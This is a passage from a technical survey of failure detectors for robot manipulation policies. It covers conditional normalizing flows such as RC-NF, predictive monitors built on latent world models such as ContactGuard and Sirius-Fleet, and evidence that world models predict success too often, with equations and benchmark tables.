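RC-NF works on the outlines of objects, which other models extract from camera images. On the real arm, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that handles both text and images, identifies the objects named in an instruction such as "place the blue ball into the open drawer" and draws a box around each in the first video frame. SAM2, an image segmentation model, turns each box into a mask (the pixels the object covers) and updates the mask from frame to frame. The system then samples a grid of points inside each mask and keeps each point's two image coordinates. The flow's input, x, consists of these coordinates over a sliding window of 12 time steps.

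This step discards color, texture and background, so a change in the wallpaper cannot cause a false alarm. It also discards a hand reaching into the scene or a spill on the table, unless a tracked object moves as a result. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) note in *VLA-FAIL* that RC-NF relies on this external perception of objects. If SAM2 loses track of the ball behind the gripper, the flow receives the wrong points and its score is unreliable.

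The flow is conditioned on the robot's state, s, which covers the joint positions, the gripper, and the position and orientation of the hand. It is also conditioned on a vector of 12 numbers, τ, that identifies the task. Zhou and colleagues trained one flow for ten tasks. They used an optimization procedure to spread ten vectors evenly over a sphere of radius 5 and assigned one to each instruction.

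These vectors don't encode the meaning of the instructions. Two tasks that both involve putting a moka pot on a stove may have vectors no closer together than those of two unrelated tasks. A new instruction therefore has no usable vector until someone assigns one and trains the flow on demonstrations of the new task.

### Coupling layers with two numbers

RC-NF passes the points through 12 flow steps. Each step rescales its input, mixes the channels, and then applies an affine coupling layer. MVT-Flow also uses affine coupling layers, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Density estimation using Real NVP*.

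Two numbers are enough to show how it works. The layer leaves the first number, x₁, unchanged and uses it to compute a scale γ and a shift β for the second:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = \gamma(x_1)\,x_2 + \beta(x_1).$$

Let γ = 1 + x₁ and β = x₁², and let the input be (2, 5). Then γ = 3 and β = 4, so the output is (2, 3·5 + 4) = (2, 19). To invert the layer, one recomputes γ and β from the first output, which is still 2, and recovers the second input as (19 − 4)/3 = 5. This works for any functions γ and β of x₁, provided γ is never zero.

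The determinant comes from the table of partial derivatives at this input:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 9 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det J = 1 \cdot 3 - 0 \cdot 9 = 3.$$

The 9 is the rate at which y₂ changes with x₁. It depends on the derivatives of γ and β, which would take a lot of work to compute if deep networks produced γ and β. But the 9 is multiplied by the zero in the top row, so the determinant is just the scale, 3. For an input of 1,000 numbers, a general determinant takes hundreds of millions of multiplications, while a coupling layer that transforms half of them only needs to sum 500 logarithms.

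RC-NF splits its window into two halves along the time axis, and the halves swap roles from one layer to the next.

A network computes γ and β from the unchanged half together with the conditions s and τ. Because s and τ are the same in both directions, the layer remains invertible, so Zhou and colleagues could make this network complex. It turns the robot's state into a query, adjusts the query according to the task vector, and uses attention to select the relevant features of the object points.

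Those features come from two branches. The first centers and rescales the points in every frame and treats all the objects as one shape, so a ball moving away from a drawer changes that shape. The second restores the information that centering removed, such as where the objects are in the image.

### The conditional score

If z is the output of the last step, the log density of the object points given the robot's state and the task is

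$$\log p(x \mid s, \tau) = \text{const} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu_\tau \rVert^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{12} \log\left|\det J_i\right|.$$

The anomaly score is the negative of this number. An ordinary flow centers its noise on zero, but RC-NF gives each task its own center, μ_τ, which is the task vector repeated to fill the dimensions of z. Ten vectors on a sphere of radius 5 can all lie about 7.5 units apart, and the noise has a scale of 1, so a window that lands near another task's center gets a very low density. *Learning Likelihoods with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2019) had already conditioned both the noise distribution and the coupling layers, but its model computes the noise's mean and variance from the conditioning input.

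Each task has one threshold for the whole run. Zhou and colleagues set it by taking the mean score on one set of successful demonstrations and adding a high percentile (the 95th in the real-arm tests) of the deviations from that mean on a second set. To keep normal scores level enough for a constant threshold, they change the sampling partway through training to draw fewer of the repetitive reaching movements and more of the varied movements near the grasp.

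This threshold comes from expert demonstrations, whereas Xu and colleagues calibrated theirs on successful runs of the trained policy. A policy that completes the task but moves slightly differently from the experts could therefore trigger more false alarms than expected from the chosen percentile.

### What the score leaves out

Zhou and colleagues describe RC-NF as monitoring the joint distribution of robot states and object trajectories. The formula covers only part of that distribution, because a joint density has two terms:

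$$\log p(x, s \mid \tau) = \log p(x \mid s, \tau) + \log p(s \mid \tau).$$

RC-NF computes only the first term, which measures how well the objects' movement fits the arm's. The second term measures how usual the arm's own state is for the task.

In the block example, suppose the gripper keeps its hold but rises 30 cm instead of 10, perhaps toward a shelf. The block also rises 30 cm, as it should given the gripper's movement, so a model that has learned this relationship gives the block's movement the highest density it can. If the gripper's rise has a standard deviation of 2 cm in successful runs, 30 cm is 10 standard deviations too far, and the missing term would lower the log density by about 50. An arm that wanders before touching anything is similarly hard to detect, since the objects are still, as they normally are at that stage.

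RC-NF may still flag some of these cases, but not reliably. When the arm's state is unlike anything in the demonstrations, the network must extrapolate, and the density it assigns could be high or low. Valko and colleagues consider points far from all past examples, which they call "isolated points", difficult to assess. Their method deliberately gives these points low anomaly scores, which suits a search for odd treatment decisions. A robot monitor should give them high scores, because an unfamiliar arm state is a reason for concern.

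Other work on conditional flows addresses this gap with a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty. *HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) uses a conditional flow for the randomness in the outcome and a second model for epistemic uncertainty. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (2023) uses several flows to model both kinds of uncertainty. A simpler addition to RC-NF would be a small flow that models the missing term, the density of the arm's state given the task.

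Baumgartner, da Silva and Urteaga (2026), in *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space*, argue against relying on the density of the observed data, because a sequence can have a high density even if it doesn't change over time as it should. Their conditional flow maps observations to a latent sequence that should follow prescribed dynamics, and a statistical test checks whether it does.

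### Results on LIBERO-Anomaly-10

To test RC-NF, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-Anomaly-10 from LIBERO-10, a public set of ten simulated household tasks. They trained the flow on 50 demonstrations of each task and then introduced three kinds of anomaly:

- **Gripper open:** the gripper stays open when it should grasp, and the object remains untouched.
- **Gripper slippage:** the gripper's friction drops to zero while it is holding an object, which slides out.
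- **Spatial misalignment:** the arm carries a book toward the left, front or right compartment of a caddy when the task is to use the back one.

The first two anomalies cover all ten tasks, and the third consists of three variants of one task. The comparison included FAIL-Detect's flow and three vision-language models.

| Detector | Gripper open (AUC) | Slippage (AUC) | Misalignment (AUC) | Average AUC |
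|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| FAIL-Detect's flow | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

GPT-5 nearly matched RC-NF on the two gripper anomalies. About three quarters of the difference between their averages comes from misalignment, where all three vision-language models performed at about chance. The average understates this difference because it gives misalignment less weight than the gripper anomalies.

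The comparison is weak evidence about current vision-language models. The models tested date from 2025 and received small images (256 by 256 pixels) once a second. Their instructions were to focus on the robot's motion rather than fine visual detail and to give a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Such coarse scores produce many ties, which makes it harder to rank moments precisely.

RC-NF's simulation results also don't include errors in finding the objects, because the first box around each object came from the simulator's exact geometry. A real installation wouldn't have that geometry.

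### What each condition contributes

Zhou and colleagues then removed parts of RC-NF one at a time.

| Version | Gripper open (AUC) | Slippage (AUC) | Misalignment (AUC) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| Without the task vector | 0.877 | 0.867 | 0.814 | 0.864 |
| Without the robot's state | 0.633 | 0.744 | 0.893 | 0.715 |
| Without the position branch | 0.905 | 0.897 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
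| Without the shape branch | 0.767 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 0.684 |

The robot's state matters most for detection when the gripper stays open. The object then stays where it was, and only the arm's movement shows that the object should have moved. Detecting misalignment depends much less on the arm's state, because the book itself goes to the wrong place.

The misalignment test is easier than it looks because none of the ten training tasks involved putting the book in the left, front or right compartment, so those movements were unfamiliar whatever the instruction. This explains how the version without the task vector could still reach 0.814. The paper's best evidence for conditioning on the task comes from a harder test, in which the team added placing the book in those three compartments to the training set as separate tasks. Each movement was then familiar and wrong only for the task at hand.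 RC-NF's performance hardly changed, but without the task vector it fell to about 0.6, and FAIL-Detect's flow fell to 0.5.

How the system represents the objects matters at least as much as conditioning. Removing the shape branch reduced performance more on average than removing either condition. Without that branch, the AUC on misalignment was 0.102, far below chance, which means the flow usually gave the wrong movements a higher density than the normal ones. This happened even though the flow still received both the robot's state and the task vector.

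### Demonstrations on a real arm

The ball-and-drawer tests used a Franka Research 3 arm and π₀ (pi-zero), a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. π₀ and RC-NF learned from the same demonstrations. RC-NF used only the fixed camera and could raise an alarm in under a tenth of a second.

The system first moves the arm back toward its starting position, which Zhou and colleagues call "homing", before it requests a new plan. The arm may stop before reaching that position, because the system returns control to π₀ as soon as the score falls below the threshold.

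In one sequence, an experimenter took the ball from the gripper and put it on the table, and the ball later rolled behind the gripper. RC-NF raised the alarm both times, and homing returned the arm to a position from which π₀ could continue. Without the monitor, π₀ kept moving toward the drawer with an empty gripper and later closed it without grasping the ball.

These demonstrations show how an alarm can lead to a recovery. Zhou and colleagues don't report success rates with and without the monitor, or a false-alarm rate for the real arm, so the demonstrations can't show how often RC-NF would prevent a failure or interrupt a run that was going well.

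### Scoring the robot's action instead

A flow can also model the robot's action, conditioned on its surroundings. Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025) did this in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* for a swarm of wheeled robots that spread out to watch over an area. Each robot broadcasts its position every three seconds and keeps moving toward the middle of the region that is closer to it than to any other robot. A hostile robot can exploit this rule by moving to a place it wants to keep unobserved, because the others then move away from it.

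The flow scores the direction and length of each robot's move, given the robot's distance and direction to the other robots and the area's borders. This context is essential because normal robots also change course when a hostile one approaches. Another network condenses the context to a fixed size, so one flow can handle swarms of 3 to 20 robots. The training data came from 350 simulated deployments in which every robot behaved normally.

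Flagging a robot after a single improbable move caused too many false alarms, so Wenger and colleagues averaged the log density over all its moves. With this average, they detected at least 80 percent of the robots using each of five hostile strategies and flagged fewer than 5 percent of normal robots. Results from 206 runs with real robots were similar, though detection rates were slightly lower.

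A drawback of averaging is that a robot that misbehaves early can bring its average back to normal with ordinary moves. Excluding hostile robots that never reached their target raised the detection rate for one strategy from 88 to 96 percent. Many of the robots that the detector missed had therefore failed to reach their target.

The two choices of condition suit different failures. RC-NF detects when an object doesn't move as it should, whatever the cause, while a density over actions detects when a robot makes the wrong move for its surroundings. The density over actions would therefore register a slipping mug only if the robot then failed to react properly.

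For a robot arm, a model of good actions given the scene is nearly a policy, and *NF-VLA* (2026) uses a normalizing flow as the policy. A monitor that used the policy's own density would flag little, because the policy mostly samples actions that are probable under that density. Wenger and colleagues avoid this problem because their flow is separate from the program that controls the robots.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) lists RC-NF among the monitors that judge only present evidence and so can miss harm that the policy's next action would cause. The paper tests eight other monitors on LIBERO-10, but not RC-NF. RC-NF's accuracy figures come from a benchmark that its developers built.

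## The case for prediction: simulating the policy in a latent dynamics model

The flows described so far score the present state or a short window of the recent past. If a gripper comes down toward a mug a centimeter off center, every frame of the approach resembles frames from successful runs, so the density stays high until a finger hits the rim and tips the mug over. By then an alarm is too late to save the run. To catch such failures earlier, Liu and colleagues built a monitor that runs the policy forward in a latent dynamics model and checks the states the robot is about to reach.

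Liu and colleagues take their examples of danger from human interventions, so they don't need to collect failures. A person watches the robot and takes over when a run looks risky, and the moments just before the takeover serve as the examples.

### A dynamics model with more than one future

A dynamics model that outputs a single next state tends to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If a ball can roll left or right, for example, the model may predict that it stays in the middle. Liu and colleagues avoid this with a conditional variational autoencoder (cVAE), a network whose extra random input, here called a code, selects among the possible outcomes.

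The cVAE has three parts. A recognition network, q, receives the present latent state z_t, the action a_t and the state that actually followed, and outputs a distribution over codes c. A decoder predicts the next state from the present state, the action and a code. A prior network learns which codes are plausible without access to the next state. The policy trains along with them on the same latent states, and for each recorded step the training minimizes

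$$L = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim q}\left[-\log \pi(a_t \mid z_t) - \log p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t, c)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(c \mid z_{t+1}, z_t, a_t)\,\|\,p(c \mid z_t, a_t)\big).$$

The term with π trains the policy to reproduce the recorded action, and the term after it trains the decoder to predict the next state. D_KL measures how much two distributions differ, so the last term keeps the distribution of the recognition network's codes close to the prior. Without it, the code could contain the whole next state. The decoder would then fail at runtime, when the next state doesn't exist yet and the codes have to come from the prior.

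Each of the 200 imagined futures starts from the same state and draws its own codes over the 10 steps.

### Two tests on the imagined states

The monitor first checks whether the imagined states are unfamiliar. It measures the distance from each imagined state to the nearest latent state in the human demonstrations, without using a density model. If the average distance over the imagined futures exceeds 0.06, the monitor calls a person.

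Averaging can hide a small chance of a bad outcome. Suppose 180 futures end 0.03 from the nearest demonstration and 20 end 0.30 away. The mean is 0.057, so the monitor raises no alarm even though one future in ten ends far from every demonstration.

States that pass this test go to a failure classifier, a recurrent network that takes the history of states and actions as input. It distinguishes normal operation by the robot, operation by the person, and the moments just before the person took over, which count as failures. Interventions and failures often occur in similar states, and Liu and colleagues found that separating them made the classifier more accurate. The monitor flags a state when the average failure score over the futures exceeds 0.6. It calls a person only when it has flagged 5 of the last 10 states, which suppresses isolated errors but delays the call by at least four steps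 after the first flag.

### Success rates with a person on call

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two real ones, each over three rounds of deployment. After each round they retrained the policy and the monitor on all the data collected so far. In round 1 a person watched every run, because the classifier had no interventions to learn from yet.

The main baseline was ThriftyDAgger, which requests human help when several copies of the policy disagree or when a learned risk estimate is high. The success rates below include runs in which a person helped. The team kept the number of interventions similar across methods, so the rates mostly reflect how well each monitor timed its requests for help.

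| Task | Predictive monitor, round 2 | Predictive monitor, round 3 | ThriftyDAgger, round 2 | ThriftyDAgger, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 98.5% | 100.0% | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| Threading (simulated) | 93.2% | 98.7% | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 83.5% | 92.5% | 50.9% | 57.5% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 80.0% | 82.9% | 62.0% | 70.0% |

Both of ThriftyDAgger's signals caused errors. The demonstrations vary when the gripper is about to grasp or release, so the copies of the policy disagreed at those moments and produced many false alarms. The risk estimate became more favorable as a task progressed, so a fixed threshold gave false alarms early and missed failures late.

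In a separate test, a person supervised every run, and the team compared the monitor's flags with the person's interventions. The monitor and the person agreed on 20 to 32 percent of the time steps that either one marked, depending on the task. The best competing method on each task reached 8 to 20 percent. This measure counts an early alarm as a disagreement, so it is a harsh test for a monitor meant to warn early.

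Only one person took part in each task, so the classifier learned that person's idea of what looks risky. The tasks were also slow enough for that person to correct most mistakes by remote control.

In an ablation on the two simulated tasks, the full monitor did better than either the unfamiliarity test or the failure classifier alone. The unfamiliarity test detected scenes that were new as a whole, while the classifier detected small errors at critical moments. Both reduced versions kept the 10-step forecast, so the experiments can't show how much of the monitor's advantage over rival methods came from forecasting and how much came from the human labels, which the rivals didn't use.

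### One world model for many tasks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, extended the method to groups of robots that perform many tasks. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, has one world model, which they trained on demonstrations of all the tasks and then froze. Each task adds only a small failure classifier and its own unfamiliarity test. On five simulated tasks, the shared model's squared prediction error was between about a quarter and nearly two thirds lower than that of models trained on one task each.

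At runtime the monitor samples 20 futures from a world model whose only input is the last 10 latent states. The model does not receive the policy's planned action, so it predicts how a scene with this recent history usually continues rather than simulating the policy. Two different plans for the same scene therefore get the same forecast.

The unfamiliarity test applies PCA-kmeans, the clustering score from the FAIL-Detect comparison, to the predicted states. The alarm threshold is a percentile of the distances to the nearest cluster center in ordinary data, and it rises as the robot needs less help. If u is the share of the work that the robot does on its own, the percentile is

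$$\theta = 95.2 - 17.7\,e^{-3.2u}.$$

The threshold is the 77.5th percentile for a task that people control entirely and the 94.5th for a fully autonomous one. At the 77.5th percentile, the test would flag more than a fifth of ordinary states. The published formula has the human share of the work in place of u, which would loosen the threshold for the worst tasks, but the accompanying explanation fits only the robot's share. Unlike a conformal threshold, this one does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

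With human help, Sirius-Fleet completed more than 95 percent of runs, both on 12 groups of simulated household tasks and on 10 real tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the alarms matched a supervisor's interventions on five simulated tasks. The match ranged from 11 to 85 percent for the unfamiliarity test, from 39 to 87 percent for the classifier and from 45 to 99 percent for the two together. Turning off a faucet was the hardest task, and placing a mug in a coffee machine was the easiest. These figures don't include false-alarm rates, and two alarms together will usually catch more than either alone. The study involved five human operators and one type of robot arm.

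### Judging a grasp before contact

In *ContactGuard*, Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026) used the forecast only to decide whether to let the gripper close. Their monitor works with any policy that outputs chunks of actions and needs no access to the policy's internals.

The monitor searches each new chunk for a command that closes the gripper. Half a second before that command, it encodes the last three images from each of three cameras and averages over the cameras, which gives one latent state of 384 numbers per moment. It then rolls a dynamics model forward 30 steps under the planned actions, to half a second after the gripper would close. A linear classifier turns the final predicted latent state into a probability of failure:

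$$P(\text{fail}) = \sigma(w^\top \tilde z_{t+30} + b),$$

where z̃ is the standardized latent state and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probability exceeds the task's threshold, the robot aborts with the gripper still open. The actions are already fixed, so the monitor doesn't have to guess what the policy would do in an imagined state, as Liu and colleagues' monitor does.

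The dynamics model learned from unlabeled recordings of the robot. It was trained to make full 30-step forecasts as well as single-step ones, so that it would learn to limit accumulating errors. The classifier, however, needs examples of failures, so the method loses the main practical advantage of the flow-based detectors. Zheng and colleagues labeled about 250 grasp attempts per task as successes or failures.

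The researchers tested the monitor on 50 live runs for each of four objects. When the monitor would have aborted a run, the robot instead paused for five seconds with the gripper open and then continued, so the researchers could see whether the grasp would have failed. Intervening usually hides whether an alarm was false. The monitor caught 82 of 94 failures and would have aborted 13 of 106 successful grasps.

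| Object | Failures caught | False aborts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 22 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0.960 |
| Box | 22 of 22 | 7 of 28 | 0.966 |
| Pencil | 19 of 22 | 3 of 28 | 0.930 |
| Towel | 19 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.904 |

### What the forecast adds

Zheng and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the earlier work. They trained the same kind of classifier without a dynamics model, one version on the present latent state alone and another on that state and the planned actions.

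| Input to the classifier | Cup (AUC) | Box (AUC) | Pencil (AUC) | Towel (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Present state and planned actions | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| Predicted state | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

The predicted state did best on every object, which supports the case for looking ahead, but the source of the gain varied. On the box and the towel, nearly all of it came from including the planned actions, and the simulation added less than 0.01, too little to mean much with 50 runs. On the pencil, all of it came from the simulation. At the chosen thresholds, the simulation also increased the number of failures caught on the towel from 13 to 19.

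The monitor computes its forecast from the images and the plan, so the forecast adds no information beyond what they contain. It helps because the dynamics model has already learned from unlabeled runs how actions change a scene, so 250 labeled attempts can be enough for a simple classifier. Larger networks that received the present state and the plan directly did no better than the linear classifier. The comparison slightly favors the forecast, which started from images of three moments, while the direct classifier received images of only one.

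FAIL-Detect, the flow-based system described earlier, reached 0.840 on the cup and 0.794 on the towel, but only 0.557 on the pencil and 0.284 on the box. It was trained without labeled failures, and it was scored here at a single moment before contact, although it was designed to run throughout the task.

Adding joint positions and efforts to ContactGuard's input lowered its accuracy on all four objects, which is relevant to the worry that FAIL-Detect's scores sometimes depend on simple robot readings. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the added readings led the model to learn shortcuts because data were scarce, though a better way of combining them with the images might help.

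They then tested whether the score depends on the planned action by keeping the images of successful attempts and swapping in the plan from a failed one. The predicted chance of failure rose in 64 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the object. They also replaced the plan with its first action repeated endlessly, so the gripper would never have closed and the grasp could not have succeeded. This result was more troubling, because the predicted chance of failure rose by 0.87 for one object but by only 0.02 for another.

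ContactGuard also has nothing to say about what to do after an abort, and each new kind of contact needs its own trigger.

### Predicted success, actual failure

The main objection to this approach is that world models tend to predict success even for actions that fail, and a monitor can't warn of a failure that its simulation doesn't show. The evidence comes from studies of large video-generation models, which researchers mostly use to evaluate policies. None of these studies tested the small monitors above.

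In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models the first frame of a real recording and the exact commands that followed, then compared the generated video with what had happened. The tasks were picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the recordings made by human operators, about 40 percent of the attempts failed. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

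The models reproduced the robot much better than the objects it handled. On one of the robots, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for arm position and 45.4 for object position. GE-Sim 2.0 was the best of the five models tested on that robot at getting the physical outcome right, scoring 72.5 for the first 30 seconds and 60.3 for full recordings of about two minutes. The other four scored between 51 and 56 for the first 30 seconds and between 33 and 42 for the full recordings.

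These scores penalize false predictions of failure and success equally, so they measure overall error rather than optimism. The forecasts were also far longer than ContactGuard's one-second forecasts. Still, about a fifth of the attempts in that robot's training data had failed or gone poorly, so a complete lack of failures in training can't explain the errors.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested world models in a setting closer to that of a predictive monitor. They let policies act inside seven world models, so that each predicted image determined the policy's next action, and made small changes to a scene known to alter the policy's success rate. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models understated the size of the effect. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the reference simulator from 100 percent to zero. Four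 models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured optimism directly in Cosmos Policy, a network that outputs actions, future images and a value for how likely the task is to succeed. They used a version fine-tuned on its standard training data to rate 484 action sequences that had failed in a simulator. It gave about 80 percent of them a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.605 for successful sequences and 0.602 for failed ones, and its AUC was 0.495, about chance.

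In tests on a real robot arm, a video model called Ctrl-World made predictions for 71 failed attempts to move a cup. For 65 of them, its prediction was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This distance measure somewhat exaggerates how often the model predicts success for failed attempts. In a later set of 15 failures, 13 predictions counted as successes by this measure, but 8 did according to a majority of three human raters.

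### Why a model can ignore the action

Xu, Hu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the training data. Suppose the data contain only one action, π(x), for each scene x. Take any predictor f(x, a) of success, and define a new one that ignores the action:

$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x)).$$

The two agree on every training example, so they fit the data equally well. Training therefore does not require the network to learn what a different action would have done in the same scene.

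Pairs of actions with different outcomes change this. If one action succeeds and another fails from the same scene, a predictor that ignores the action must give both the same score. Under the standard logistic loss, its total loss on the pair is at least 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A predictor whose scores for the two actions differ by Δ can reduce the loss to

$$2\ln\left(1 + e^{-\Delta/2}\right),$$

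which is about 0.25 for Δ = 4. The argument proves that training on ordinary data permits the shortcut. Whether a given network takes it is a separate matter, since similar scenes with different actions may teach it something.

### Repairing the optimism

Xu, Hu and colleagues propose a repair, CureWM, that creates such contrasts. It alters the actions in a successful demonstration from some moment on, for example by weakening the grip, opening the gripper too early or tilting the wrist. They ran each altered sequence at several severities and recorded whether the task still succeeded. For the simulated experiments, they added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 original training records and fine-tuned the network without changing its design.

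The share of failed sequences rated above 0.5 fell from 80 to 30 percent, and the AUC rose from 0.495 to 0.743. Three further training runs did less well, leaving 38 to 43 percent of failed sequences above 0.5. On the real arm, the number of failed attempts given success-like predictions fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30.

The contrast between actions seems to matter more than the presence of failures. Successful sequences had an average value 0.014 higher than failed ones when the training data contained 140 ordinary failures of the policy, and 0.124 higher when it contained 140 failures made by altering demonstrations instead. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the starting point that altered demonstrations share with the originals may not fully explain the larger difference.

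*DreamTrue* (2026) is another attempt to correct world models by training them on alternative actions. The uncorrected models showed tasks as completed after failed grasps, and the correction reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Neither result yet shows a reliable alarm. CureWM's network misclassified 38 percent of successful sequences as failures, up from 31 percent. On a set of longer tasks called LIBERO-10, its AUC stayed at chance, and the network scored nearly every sequence below 0.5, including 99 percent of successes and all but 2.5 percent of failures. On the real arm, failure detection relied on a recorded image of how the same attempt ends when it succeeds, which a monitor wouldn't have during a live run.

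The repair, fine-tuning on altered grasps, can also harm the policy when the same network predicts and acts. In one simulated test, it reduced successful drawer openings from 28 of 30 to 17 of 30. A separate dynamics model, such as ContactGuard's, would avoid this problem.

The small monitors' forecasts could in principle be too favorable in the same way. Sirius-Fleet's world model learned only from demonstrations and has no action input, so its forecasts should lean toward how demonstrations continue. Liu and colleagues' dynamics model receives the action, but people stepped in before most failures, so its training data contain many risky states followed by a rescue. Their classifier learned from states the robot actually reached, and its training doesn't correct for overly favorable forecasts.

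ContactGuard is better protected because its classifier learned from forecasts, including forecasts of grasps that later failed. The classifier can use any consistent difference between forecasts of failed and successful grasps, even if a predicted failure looks much like a success. ContactGuard's results on live runs indicate that such differences exist half a second before a grasp.

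## Treating the dynamics model's own errors as the alarm

World models tend to predict success too often, so some monitors check how accurate the forecast was instead of looking for failures in it. Their designers train a dynamics model only on normal runs, which requires no labeled failures, and treat a wrong or uncertain prediction as a sign of something new. If the model wrongly predicts a successful grasp, the next camera image will contradict the prediction, and the monitor can use that error as a warning.

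Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, applied this idea to DreamerV3, which trains a policy inside a world model. Both networks learn from the same data, so they assume that when the world model predicts badly, the policy is also in a situation its training didn't cover. At each step, their monitor predicts the next 16 steps, then averages the prediction error once those steps have passed. The error rose with each fall when they raised gravity by 50 percent for a simulated walking figure, and it peaked clearly when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick.

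Other faults were harder to separate from normal variation. The model's error for a simulated arm was about 1.5 while the arm picked up a ball normally and about 0.4 while it held the ball. Tripling the elbow joint's gear ratio then raised the error to about 1.0, so a fixed threshold high enough to tolerate the pickup would miss the fault. Averaging over all sensor readings hid some other changes that were often visible in individual readings.

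### Prediction error and predictive spread

Suppose a model predicts an object's position after a push as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation. The prediction error is the distance between the mean and the observed position, and the predictive spread is the standard deviation.

| Situation | Prediction (cm) | Observed (cm) | Error | Spread | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
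| Ordinary block | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 10.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Block glued to the table | 10.0 ± 0.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Object of an unfamiliar shape | 10.0 ± 1.5 | 10.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.07 |
| Familiar ball that rolls unpredictably | 10.0 ± 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The glued block looks ordinary before the push, so only the model's prediction error reveals it. For the unfamiliar object, the model's prediction happens to be correct, and only the spread of its predictions is high. The ball is harmless, but the error and spread are both high for it.

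Dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation stops the ball from raising an alarm, but it does the same for the unfamiliar object. A common compromise is the negative log-likelihood of the observation, the same score as in the gripper-gap example, but with the mean and standard deviation taken from the model's prediction. This score includes the logarithm of the standard deviation, which penalizes uncertain predictions. The four situations then score −1.3, 198.6, 1.3 and 1.6. The glued block scores far higher than the others, but the unfamiliar object still scores slightly lower than the ball. A single standard deviation does not distinguish randomness in the world from a lack of data.

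The monitor can also compute the spread before the robot moves. It can compute the error only after the next observation, so the push has already gone wrong by the time the error rises.

The model learns the spread from normal runs only, so the spread may not grow when the input is unlike the training data. An alternative is to train several models and measure how much their predictions disagree, as the safety filter UNISafe does.

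### A two-armed robot in a data center

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the two signals within one model. Their two-armed robot handles cables in a data center. A technician steered it from more than 7,000 miles away, so the recordings don't show a learned policy in control. In most of the failures, the robot dropped the cable.

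NVIDIA's pretrained Cosmos Tokenizer compresses the images from the gripper cameras into latent states. A small transformer takes the recent latent states, joint readings and actions and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next latent state. The spread score is the average of these standard deviations, and the error score is the squared difference between the predicted and observed latent states. Because the encoder was already trained, the team had to fit only about 570,000 parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as in the learned detectors used for comparison.

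Ward and colleagues used 83 normal runs for training and validation. They repeatedly split another 14 in half, set the threshold on one half and tested on the other. The spread caught 95.1 percent of failures and passed 87.9 percent of normal runs, while the error caught 87.5 percent and passed 88.3 percent. The flow-based score logpZO caught more failures than the error but fewer than the spread. Ward and colleagues say the spread caught more failures than the error because a prediction can match the outcome by chance, as with the unfamiliar object. But the test set had only nine failed runs, so the difference amounts to less than one run.

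In one recording, the spread rose when the gripper approached a cable. It was also high during aborted grasps, which were rare in the training data but which the team does not count as failures. It climbed steeply when the robot pulled at a cable that was already plugged in, shortly before the drop. Once the dropped cable was out of view, the spread returned to normal, because an empty-handed robot is common in the training data. A monitor using the spread therefore has to keep its alarm on after the spread falls.

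A follow-up study, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026), got good results from the error in a different task, in which a robot's camera has to get a clear view of a gauge. The researchers trained one model on good views and another on known kinds of bad view, such as a partly hidden gauge, and labeled a video anomalous if both models predicted it badly. At the best threshold, the latent prediction error correctly sorted 41 of 45 good views, 34 of 37 known failures and 48 of 53 anomalies, such as glare. A pixel-by-pixel image error correctly sorted fewer than half of each group. But the second model needs recordings of failures, and the study didn't test predictive spread.

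### Noisy sensors

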